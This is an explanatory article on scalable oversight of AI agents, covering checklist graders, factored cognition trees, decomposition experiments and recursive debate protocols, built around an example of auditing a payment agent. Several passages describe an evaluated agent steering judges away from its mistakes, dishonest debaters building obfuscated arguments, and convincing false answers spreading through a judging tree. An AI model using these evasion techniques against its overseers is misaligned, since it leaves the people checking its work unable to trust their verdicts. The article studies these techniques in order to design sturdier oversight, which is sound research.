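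Randomly leaving out criteria during training is less effective when the criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both are absent only 25% of the time. Removing related criteria together worked better. A designer who asks about authorization twice to reduce misses should therefore keep or remove both questions together during training.

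These three experiments show that a good score from the grader used in training is weak evidence. Mu and colleagues reused the propositions from training in their automatic tests, which is one reason they also had people evaluate the chatbots. If the payment company trains its agent on the ten checks, it should measure the checks' error rates again on the trained agent's logs, with labels from people or a judge that wasn't used in training. The experiments don't show whether splitting makes a grader easier or harder to exploit, because none of them trained a model against an overall judgment for comparison.

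## Factored cognition: trees of sub-questions answered separately

If the payment agent runs for a year, its log may be too long for any judge to read and too varied for a list of questions written in advance. The company could instead use factored cognition, in which each person or model sees little more than one small piece of the question. Ought set out the underlying hypothesis in 2018, that sophisticated reasoning can be broken into many small and mostly independent tasks. If the hypothesis holds for safety judgments, people could trust an answer that none of them could have worked out alone, because each step was simple enough to get right.

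The questions form a tree, with the main question as its root and the questions that nobody splits further as its leaves. Suppose the main question is whether the agent handled the year's payments safely. One question below it is whether the agent confirmed every changed account number, and a leaf below that is whether a particular email came from the supplier. The judge at the leaf misses a wrong letter in the sender's address and answers "yes". The judge one level up receives this answer but not the email, and reports that the agent confirmed the change. If nothing else is wrong, the verdict at the root is "safe". A judge using an ordinary checklist usually has the whole log and might notice the odd address while answering another question, but in the tree only the judge at the leaf sees the email.

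*When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (Wei, Lawrie and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that was asked whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The text described Deerhunter only as an American rock band, but the model answered "yes" for each band separately and therefore "yes" overall. Wei and colleagues read 50 errors from a model that answered questions in steps like this. In 21 of them, the dataset's reference answers were at fault. Of the other 29, 20 came from a wrong intermediate answer and nine from the last step.

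### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought tested the hypothesis on people in 2020. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they had to be at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not they believed it, using sub-claims supported by short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

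The judges did not see the review. Some saw one sub-claim with the quotes for and against it. Others saw the main claim with its sub-claims, which they had to assume were true. Each judge estimated the probability that the claim they saw was true. The analysis covers 49 argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The two-level versions averaged 4.2 steps. Ought collected 2,722 judgments, including some on the claims alone and some on one-level trees, in which the quotes supported the main claim directly.

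Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed. A step passed if a chosen percentile of its judges' probability estimates was above a chosen threshold. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, for example, about three quarters of the judges had to consider the step more likely true than not. The best setting for two-level trees used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%, so a single estimate below 23% was usually enough to reject a claim.

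| | Claim alone | One level | Two levels | Two levels, 25th percentile and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted claims that were true (precision) | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| True claims accepted (recall) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Correct verdicts (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Ought chose the settings for the first three columns after seeing the data, picking those that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so 0.69 is a modest improvement and 0.59 is hardly one. At the best setting, the two-level trees accepted only one of the 25 false claims. But with so few false claims, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%, even before allowing for the tuning.

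The second level added very little. Judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim with two-level trees than with one-level trees, and some of the judges with two-level trees had more text to read. The hypothesis depends on deeper trees working better, which the experiment therefore doesn't show.

Another result depends less on the tuning. With each step scored at the 25th percentile of its judges' estimates, nine trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one tree for true claims. The judges found a very weak step in about a third of the false arguments without seeing the review.

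Recall was low partly because every step had to pass. If steps failed independently, a recall of 0.42 over 4.2 steps would mean each step of a true argument passed about 81% of the time. Judges also disagreed widely about individual steps, and on average they thought most claims were true, including the false ones. Averaging their estimates would have let more false claims through.

#### Why the verdicts were wrong

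Ought then examined the errors made using the 25th percentile and a 50% threshold. Nine were misses (false claims accepted) and 12 were false alarms (true claims rejected).

In eight of the nine misses, the judges overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no sub-claim linked the excitement to the politics. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals and no sentence in the review stated what was missing. Eight of the nine misses also involved a step that was too complex for the judges, so some of the difficulty remained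 after the question was split.

Sometimes the evidence against a claim existed but was too long to quote. Let $S$ be a false claim, $q$ a quote that seems to support it and $t$ the whole review. Ought describes these cases as

$$P(S\mid q)>0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

The "kids" and "brats" mentioned earlier are an example. The evidence that they were adults was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal could contain only 200.

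Six of the 12 false alarms had a similar cause, in that the evidence for a true claim was indirect or ambiguous. In one film review, the approval came through only in a long description of how a decent woman copes with an old racist, a traffic jam and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, and no single sentence expressed much of an opinion. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12.

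Safety evidence can also be spread thinly across many invoices. Suppose the payment agent gradually becomes less careful, asking slightly fewer questions about each new invoice. Leaf judges who each see one invoice would all correctly find nothing wrong. The company needs at least one judge to compare invoices over time, and someone has to think to include that comparison as a sub-question.

Ought suggested larger trees, simpler steps and rebuttals in the form of arguments, but had not tested these changes. Its staff wrote both the claims and the arguments for them, and picked claims that suited two-level trees, so the results may not apply to claims from other sources.

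### Can people split hard problems at all?

Critics of factored cognition doubt that people can split most hard problems well, and their main evidence comes from ordinary work. For example, a business owner may know what a contract has to achieve, while a lawyer knows contract law. If the problem split cleanly, the two would write as good a contract as an owner who is also an expert in contract law. The critics expect the single expert to do better, because the owner doesn't know which details matter legally and the lawyer doesn't know which ones matter to the business. Companies have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem but haven't solved it.

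People on large engineering projects divide the work, but they talk constantly. Ten engineers can design a better product than one, partly because each learns much of what the others are doing. Someone who knows about both the product's laser and its software may realize that the easiest way to fix a problem with the laser is to change the software. If 100 people replaced the ten and each had a tenth of the time, nobody would understand enough to notice this. The judges in a tree work under much the same conditions as those 100 people.

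The critics accept that some problems split well, such as making goods on a production line. But they object that a safety strategy based on splitting has to work for every sub-problem that comes up, and a single one that people can't split without losing something important may spoil the result.

They also cite Ought's relay experiment on programming puzzles, which was written up in July 2020. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems solved by writing programs. Each participant had a few minutes to work on a problem and leave notes in a shared document for the next. According to one participant, people spent most of their time trying to understand the notes and often repeated one another's work. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a few minutes.

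The relay's poor results are weaker evidence against trees than they seem, because a relay passes the whole unfinished problem from person to person, whereas a tree gives each person a self-contained question and returns the answer to whoever asked it. One of the organizers later said that the choice of problems, the teams or the software might have caused them, and that little could be concluded about the larger question. But understanding the task did take up much of each short time slot. If someone has five minutes for a sub-question and needs four to understand it, splitting the work further makes this worse.

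Defenders reply that the experiments were too small. In the discussion of *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, one commenter recalls that Ought had talked from early on about much larger trees, with software doing some of the splitting and the system storing solutions for reuse. The commenter also argues that Ought tried tasks hard enough that success would have supported a case for safety, such as solving the hardest exercise in a textbook, but did not design tests whose failure would refute the hypothesis. That is a fair reading of the failures, but it leaves the hypothesis with little evidence in its favour.

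Another reply is that a tree of models differs from a company. Copies of one model don't compete for promotion, and a good procedure for dividing work has to be developed only once, while a company must teach it to every employee. The critics answer that small start-ups whose staff share a goal have coordination problems too, and that organizations tend to work less well as they grow.

The dispute is about whether the sub-questions are easier to judge than the whole. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), splitting is useful only if they are, and whether they are remains an open question for AI safety research. One of its examples is judging how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. This is only one part of a larger safety assessment, yet experts may disagree about the answer, and an error could invalidate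 every assessment that cites the experiment.

### Trees of language models

With models, researchers can test trees with thousands of steps and show each model only its own part. In an early test, EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems that it could rarely solve in one go. On nested expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15% to 66% at the lowest level of nesting. At three levels, accuracy with steps was only 17%, compared with 1.6% without them. For functions defined in terms of other functions, where each level multiplied the number of calculations, accuracy with splitting fell from 22% to 5.7% to 0.9% as the number of levels increased.

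EleutherAI points out that the final answer is right only if every step is right. On word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, with or without steps, probably because the individual steps were still too hard. Newer models can solve simpler problems without splitting them into steps. In *OrchestraBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 got sums with three operations right every time, whether or not it split them.

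#### Summarizing a book in pieces

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used a tree to summarize novels, a task with no single right answer. The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time. It summarized short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People trained it by writing summaries and comparing the model's attempts. They usually did this without reading the book, which made each training example over 50 times cheaper.

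For the final test, people read 40 popular books published in 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5, but on average they were much worse than human summaries. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than any of the individual steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from level to level. The people rating a step compared the summary only with the text the model had received, so a faithful summary of a wrong summary could get a high rating.

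One error came from *Pride and Prejudice*, where a man asks the main character for "her hand". The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a proposal of marriage. To reduce such errors, Wu and colleagues also gave each step the summaries of earlier passages. Those summaries can't help when a detail becomes important only later, as in a mystery novel, or when a theme consists of many small hints, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary. Moving the boundaries between passages also changed the summaries considerably.

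A safety evaluator that summarizes a long log before judging it has the same weakness. Its summary for May might leave out an email to an unknown address because the email looks minor at the time and becomes important only in August, when the agent pays the recipient.

#### Separate contexts make the steps count

Splitting may also make the reasoning a better record of how the model reached its answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, by researchers at Anthropic, measured this in 2023 with a model related to Claude 1.3. It answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in several ways. It could reason step by step as usual, write and answer sub-questions in one context, or answer each sub-question in a fresh context without the original question:

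| | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points but made the model much less likely to follow the user's wrong suggestion. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7% the model reached with worked examples but no written reasoning. Badly phrased sub-questions may explain some of the loss. The model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, received no useful answer, and then asked it again.

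The researchers take the middle row as evidence that the written steps helped determine the answer, so an auditor can learn something real by reading them. But the more a verdict depends on its sub-answers, the more easily a wrong one can change it. With ordinary reasoning, more than 90% of planted mistakes left the final answer unchanged, compared with about two thirds when the model answered sub-questions separately.

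### When the direct and split answers disagree

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting questions still helps stronger models. Nine models answered 1,433 factual questions from six datasets without looking anything up. For example, "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital?" splits into naming the founding members, naming their capitals and picking the northernmost. The researchers checked every split by hand, so any difference in accuracy comes from how the models answered, not from bad sub-questions.

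Each model answered directly, then with all the sub-questions in one prompt, then with one sub-question per call. These are averages over the six datasets for four of the models:

| Model | Direct accuracy | Change with one prompt | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 points | +7.2 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 points | +11.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 points | −3.1 points |
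| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 points | −3.7 points |

The two frontier models gained almost nothing from seeing the sub-questions and lost accuracy when they answered them in separate calls. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that these models already work through such steps internally. Newer models are stronger, so they are unlikely to gain more on questions of this difficulty. Splitting might still help with questions they can't yet answer directly.

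*Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation* (2026) found a similar pattern in judging when the judge had access to the evidence. Three Claude models answered 22 standard questions about possible bias in each of 187 clinical trials. The weakest, Haiku 4.5, had an agreement score with experts of 0.340 when it answered all the questions together and 0.416 when it answered one per call. Separating the questions made little difference for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. But in a test on legal documents, agreement began to fall once a single call contained about 20 criteria, even with the strongest kind of model tested. A company with a strong judge may therefore need to split a very long list of questions, but not necessarily into single questions.

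Madhwal and colleagues also used the split answers to detect errors. If a model gives one answer directly and a different one through sub-questions, at least one must be wrong. On CRAG, one of the six datasets, GPT-5.1's direct answer and its answer from the one-prompt version disagreed on 18% of questions. Based on the published rates, the direct answer was wrong in about three quarters of those cases, compared with about a quarter of the cases where the two agreed. Disagreement was a much less useful sign of error for the smallest models, which were often wrong both ways.

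Disagreement can't reveal an error that both answers share. On CRAG, it caught only 40% of GPT-5.1's wrong direct answers. Asking the model whether it was sure did better there, and combining the two warnings did better still. Across the three models the paper treats in detail, though, disagreement was the better warning in 17 of 18 comparisons. Disagreement also doesn't show which answer to trust. Madhwal and colleagues read through frontier models' disagreements and found that both answers were wrong in 67% of them. The right response to a disagreement is to send the case to someone else or have the model say it doesn't know.

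The payment company could use this by asking one judge for an overall verdict on each month's log, running the tree on the same log, and having a person read the logs on which the two disagree. It shouldn't expect three quarters of the disagreements to expose an error in the overall verdict. GPT-5.1's direct answers were wrong on 14% to 46% of questions, depending on the dataset, so there were many errors to find. If nearly all the company's logs are safe and its overall judge rarely errs, most disagreements will be false alarms from the tree. The comparison also used five to six times as many tokens as a direct answer. Nobody checks the company's splits by hand, so some disagreements will come from a bad split, but the company would want to know about those too.

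### How a tree can correct its own errors

Whether a larger tree is less reliable depends on how many errors each level stops. Suppose every judge above the leaves combines $b$ answers, and each error in those answers has a probability $s$ of surviving, meaning that it makes the combined answer wrong as well. If each judge also makes a new error with probability ε, the error rate $k$ levels above the leaves satisfies

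$$e_k \le \varepsilon + b\,s\,e_{k-1}, \qquad e_0=\varepsilon.$$

If $bs$ is below 1, the error rate never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-bs)$, however deep the tree. If it is above 1, the limit grows with every level. With ten answers per judge and ε = 1%, the limits are:

| Errors that survive each level | One level up | Two levels up | Three levels up (1,000 leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.75% | 1.9% |
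| 10% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| 20% | 3% | 7% | 15% |
| 100% | 11% | no useful limit | no useful limit |

A judge who combines ten answers has to catch more than 90% of the errors in them to keep the total bounded. Under the all-must-pass rule, a single false alarm always makes a safe log fail, unless someone checks the failed answer before applying the rule.

Judges can stop an error from spreading much more easily if it is visible. *OrchestraBench* planted failures in chains of steps carried out by Claude. Tool faults did not spread to later steps at all, but silent errors, such as a plausible but wrong result, spread to an average of 0.93 later steps in three-step chains and 4.67 in seven-step chains. The leaf judges in a safety evaluation should therefore be able to answer "I can't tell from this email" instead of having to guess. The judge above must then reword the question or supply more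 of the log, because repeating the question, as Claude sometimes did, achieves nothing.

A judge can also decide what a good answer needs before seeing one. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a model that delegates parts of a task to copies of itself. Before a copy starts work, the model writes a short list of weighted criteria for success, so it can't adjust them to fit the result. Using these criteria to choose between results improved the final success rate without further training. In the payment case, the judge could require in advance that any "yes" about a confirmed account include the sender's full address and the address on file. Two judges would then see the wrong letter instead of one, though if the same model fills both roles, it may overlook the letter twice.

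A reader can also check an answer later if it refers to its source. Wu and colleagues note that someone with access to the whole tree can trace an isolated fact in a book summary back to the original text. This works for the marriage proposal, but a theme that the summaries left out gives the reader nothing to trace.

The table also assumes that every error has the same chance of surviving, but some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. Critics of factored cognition worry that a large tree selects for these. A leaf judge might ignore the question and report that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and judges at each level might pass this on because it sounds important. Suppose that 5% of errors convince everyone and the rest convince no one. The first level then stops 95% of the errors it receives, as in the top row of the table, but later levels can't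 stop the ones that remain. With 1,000 leaves and independent errors, the root verdict would be wrong about 43% of the time, instead of at most 1.9%.

When the root verdict is "unsafe", a person can follow the failed answers down to a leaf and check it. A "safe" verdict under the all-must-pass rule depends on every leaf. If one of 1,000 leaves is wrong, reading 50 at random gives only a 5% chance of finding it. Debate adds an opponent who has a reason to look for the wrong leaf and show it to the judge.

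## Debate when the party who splits the question may be dishonest

A tree of sub-questions works only if whoever splits the question is trying to help. If the company asks the payment agent to show that its own payments for the year were safe, the agent could choose sub-questions that steer the judge away from anything it did wrong. Recursive debate guards against this by letting an opponent choose which part of the tree the judge sees.

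### One path down the tree

In a debate between Alice and Bob, Alice claims that all the year's payments were safe and supports this with ten sub-claims, such as that the agent confirmed every changed account number. Bob picks the sub-claim he thinks is false. Alice splits it into ten smaller claims, and Bob picks again. After three rounds, they reach a claim that a person can check directly, such as that a particular email came from the supplier's address. The judge checks only this claim. Alice wins if it is true, and Bob wins if it is false.

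The full tree has 1,000 leaves, but the judge reads only one. Suppose Alice's main claim is false and Bob can always find a false sub-claim beneath any false claim. He then leads the judge to a false leaf every time, so Alice wins only if the judge gets that leaf wrong. A judge who misses 1% of false leaves reaches the wrong verdict 1% of the time, however large the tree.

If Alice's claim is true, Bob has no false leaf to pick, and she loses only if the judge wrongly rejects a true one. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly reject about ten of the 1,000 leaves. If Bob picks blindly, Alice loses 1% of the time, but if he can predict the judge's mistakes, he can pick one of those ten and make her lose. Errors therefore stay small only if the judge is reliable on every leaf or Bob can't tell which leaves the judge will get wrong.

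Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read in the ideal case. Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation, Bob points to a step that doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge checks that step. For a calculation with $s$ steps, the judge reads at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits: $\log_2 s$ to see where Bob is pointing, one for the result of that step and two for its inputs. For a million steps, that is 23 bits. The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the wrong step if there is one.

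Debates between people turned out to need many more rules. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests in which human debaters argued about physics problems. Barnes told the podcast host Filan that the debaters knew more physics than the judges, who came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

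In a debate about melting icebergs, one debater exploited ambiguity by using "the iceberg" sometimes to include the air bubble inside it and sometimes to mean only the ice. If the debaters are models, the remedy is to save a copy of each debater when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what it meant, and because the copy has no record of the later debate, it can't tailor its answer to it. A debater could also mislead with sub-claims that were all true, so the new rules let the opponent dispute whether the sub-claims support the main claim. Finally, a debater could keep steering the debate towards something pointless, so debaters lose a few points for choosing where it goes next. A debater who knows where the mistake is regains the points on reaching it, but one who is attacking a sound argument never does.

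### Obfuscated arguments

No change of rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that some step must be wrong but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors other than itself, and splits this into the sub-claims that it has none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but being able to say which for any X would amount to factoring the number.

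The honest debater argues that the number isn't prime according to the test, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater replies that the proof must contain a mistake that is too hard to find. For both sides, the judge therefore sees an argument and an opponent who insists it is wrong but can't show where.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge, since an error in a short proof should be much easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. They worried more about the physics questions, on icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, because there they could write false arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build such an argument, the debater starts with an answer to defend and picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater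 argues that the sub-claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support a false answer easily. The debater doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false, so the opponent has no hidden knowledge to uncover.

Honest arguments had a different problem. Two honest argument trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of either written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about a leaf was whether its probability was about 100% or 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

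Such a figure can come from their scoring rule, which compares the debaters' probabilities on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a probability of 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%. The honest debater then scores $\ln(0.999/0.96)$, or 0.04, more than the opponent if the leaf is true, but $\ln(0.04/0.001)$, or 3.69, less if it is false. On average, the honest debater outscores the opponent only if the judge thinks the leaf is at least 98.9% likely to be true. The opponent doesn't need to express more doubt than this, because if 30 claims must all hold and each has an independent 96% chance of being true, the chance that they all hold is only 29%.

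There is little evidence on how reliably people or models can produce obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown this ability by experiment. They had written some obfuscated arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice. Barnes also thought that a judge's own knowledge would matter. Someone who knows some mechanics might find an argument about mechanics suspiciously complicated, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics.

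### Finding one flaw by chance

If Bob can't tell which sub-claim is false, he has to guess. Suppose Alice splits every claim into $q$ sub-claims and exactly one of them is false each time. Bob picks it with probability $1/q$, so after $d$ levels he reaches the false leaf with probability

$$\frac{1}{q^d}.$$

If each claim splits into ten sub-claims, a debate three levels deep has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the false leaf, and it takes about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. With six levels, it takes about three million. A model that loses one debate in a thousand for making a false claim gets almost no training signal to stop. The debate doesn't save any work either. Barnes and Christiano point out that with the resources for so many checks, the debaters could write out their entire arguments and have a checker read every step.

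They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random checking would find a flaw in it if there were one. This is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough that it can't be wrong unless many of its parts are wrong. Two newer protocols try to use this robustness.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make Bob's task easier. He no longer has to find the false sub-claim, only to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

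1. Alice states her answer and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely each combination of answers is.
4. A computer draws one set of answers from Bob's probabilities and applies the combination rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", her reward is this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", it is the reverse. Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
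5. Alice picks the sub-claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they return to step 2 with that sub-claim.
6. At the last level, a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

Step 4 rewards Alice for catching Bob in an inconsistency. Suppose he gives a 90% probability to the claim that the agent confirmed all ten changed accounts. He then says each account has an independent 95% chance of having been confirmed, which implies only a 60% chance for all ten. If Alice said 90% was too high, she gains 0.3 on average, before the scaling that makes later rounds count for more.

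#### Soundness

Soundness means that a dishonest Alice can't do well on average, even if nobody can find the flaw in her argument. Suppose her claim is false because one of its ten sub-claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. He therefore gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each sub-claim 90%, which is consistent. Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge checks it next, she gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where it is true and loses 0.9 in the one where it is false, so on average she gains nothing.

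Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some Bob can do about this well against any Alice, using an amount of computation that depends on hers. The bound includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ because Bob has to keep track of every combination of answers. This factor is 512 with three sub-claims per split and about a billion with ten. The proof doesn't provide a way to build Bob, because its method requires the true answers. Training would have to produce a good estimator some other way.

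#### Completeness and stability

Completeness means that an honest Alice can win no matter what Bob does. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he must either contradict himself at some level or continue until the human judge contradicts him. The rewards grow with each level, so Alice's gain from either contradiction is larger than her earlier losses.

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument isn't stable. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true, but Bob gives the same estimates as before, 0% for the main claim and 90% for each sub-claim. He is off by 1 on the main claim but by only 0.1 on each sub-claim. If he does the same at the next two levels, his error shrinks to 0.01 and then to 0.001, so Alice earns almost nothing for telling the truth. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument, and the debate provides no way to tell the two cases apart.

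Completeness therefore requires that Alice can find a stable way to split the claim, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities can't change the verdict much. The sensitivity ρ measures how much the verdict can change in response, and it is 10 for ten sub-claims that must all hold. Soundness doesn't require stability, so the protocol still rejects false claims without it, though it also rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments.

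The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The original definition used conditional probabilities (how likely a sub-claim is given the answers to others). The corrected one limits changes in marginal probabilities (how likely each sub-claim is on its own). After each split, the debate continues with a single sub-claim, so it can test only Bob's marginal probability for that sub-claim. Small errors in ten marginal probabilities can add up to a large error in the verdict, depending on how the answers are related. In the example, each sub-claim has a 10% chance of being false. If the sub-claims were independent, all ten would be true 35% of the time, but Bob can claim that exactly one is always false, which reduces the chance that all ten are true to 0. A definition based on marginal probabilities has to allow for such dependence between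 sub-claims.

With a stable argument, an honest Alice earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average. A dishonest Alice earns at most this amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. We can therefore use her average payoff to check whether training has worked. The difference in payoff between honesty and dishonesty also shrinks with $\rho^d$ instead of $q^d$, so it stays much larger if Alice cites 99 pieces of evidence and $\rho$ is only 4.

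### Objecting to a sensitive split

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that doesn't need Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. These answers must support her claim under a combination rule that both sides accepted in advance. Bob then calculates the rule's sensitivity at those answers. If it is above an agreed limit, he objects and Alice loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one until a person judges the last sub-claim.

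Bob doesn't pick every sub-claim with the same probability. His calculation gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$, chosen so that any set of answers that would change the verdict if reversed has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that achieves this is ρ. If Alice's claim is false, her wrong answers form such a set, since correcting them would change the verdict. Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, so he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking one that Alice answered wrongly. She must then defend that wrong answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. After $d$ levels,

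$$P(\text{Alice loses}) \ge \rho^{-d}.$$

Bob doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, because he can check one at random. Li and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that has done a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the claim if a majority of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them meet this standard. If there is actually no majority, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66, or 26%, chance of finding one she is wrong about. The sensitivity is 66/17, or 3.9, which Li and colleagues round to 4.

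Now suppose Alice says that 50 papers support the claim. A single false one would overturn the majority, so Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the sensitivity is 50. If the limit is 4, Bob objects and Alice loses, even if all 50 papers are correct. She would also lose with 65 papers in favour, where the sensitivity is 4.06.

If the argument has the same structure at each of three levels, the differences become enormous:

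| Alice's answers at each level | Lowest chance that one debate exposes a false claim | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 in favour | 1.7% | 174 |
| All of ten, and all must hold | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 50 of 99 in favour | 0.0008% | About 374,000 |

These figures assume that the human judge never makes a mistake. If the company holds 174 debates and rejects the claim when Alice loses any of them, it is applying an all-must-pass rule to the debates, and false alarms compound again. A judge who wrongly rejects 0.1% of true final claims would make an honest Alice lose at least one debate 16% of the time. The company could instead compare how often Alice loses with how often she would lose from the judge's mistakes alone, but it would need more debates to tell the difference.

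This guarantee holds for each individual question, and following the rules honestly is the best strategy for both debaters, whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is weaker because it holds on average over many questions and Bob's strategy can depend on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgment is a black box, meaning that a checker can ask a person a question and see the answer but knows nothing about how the person reached it. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the final questions are different. A checker that wants to be right with probability at least $1-\delta$ must then ask at least

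$$(1-2\delta)\rho^d$$

questions. This is true even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole tree. With ten sub-claims that must all hold at each of three levels, being right 95% of the time takes at least 900 questions out of a possible 1,000. A checker that asks fewer leaves some decisive set of answers that it will probably not look at, and it can't notice if those answers change.

Computer scientists have overcome similar limits elsewhere by using the internal structure of the calculation they want to check. Doing this for human judgment would require something like reading the code a person's mind runs on, which Li and colleagues think is implausible.

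### Honest arguments that lose

Both protocols can reject a true claim if every argument that Alice can find for it is sensitive. The most natural argument for safety is sensitive. For example, the claim that the agent made no unauthorized payment all year is true only if every payment was authorized. If a single split covers 1,000 payments, the sensitivity is 1,000, so Alice loses under any reasonable limit even if all of them were authorized.

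The opposite claim, that the log is unsafe, is much easier to defend. Alice names one unauthorized payment and says that all the others were authorized. Only her answer about that payment affects the verdict, so the sensitivity is 1 and the debate can focus on that payment. A company can therefore use these protocols to confirm a violation with far less work than it would need to confirm that there were none.

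Long mathematical proofs have the same difficulty, because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and use debate for the less precise ones. Similarly, the payment company could use code to check that every transfer matches an approved invoice, and hold debates only on questions that require judgment.

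It could also ask Alice for overlapping evidence. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, Alice provides so many tests that her code probably works even if Bob doubts each one. For payments, the evidence might include bank statements, confirmations from suppliers and a second reading of a random sample of the log. No single mistake would then change the verdict, but the conclusion would be weaker, because such evidence can show that violations are rare but can hardly show that there were none.

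An honest Alice may also lose because she can't answer the sub-claims. Completeness in both protocols requires her to answer every sub-claim that comes up, but experts often know things from experience that they can't break down into steps a layperson could check. For example, a model might rely on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to say how well it worked on each part of the training data, and Barnes told Filan that it would be unreasonable to expect a model to remember this.

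### Experiments with weak judges and human judges

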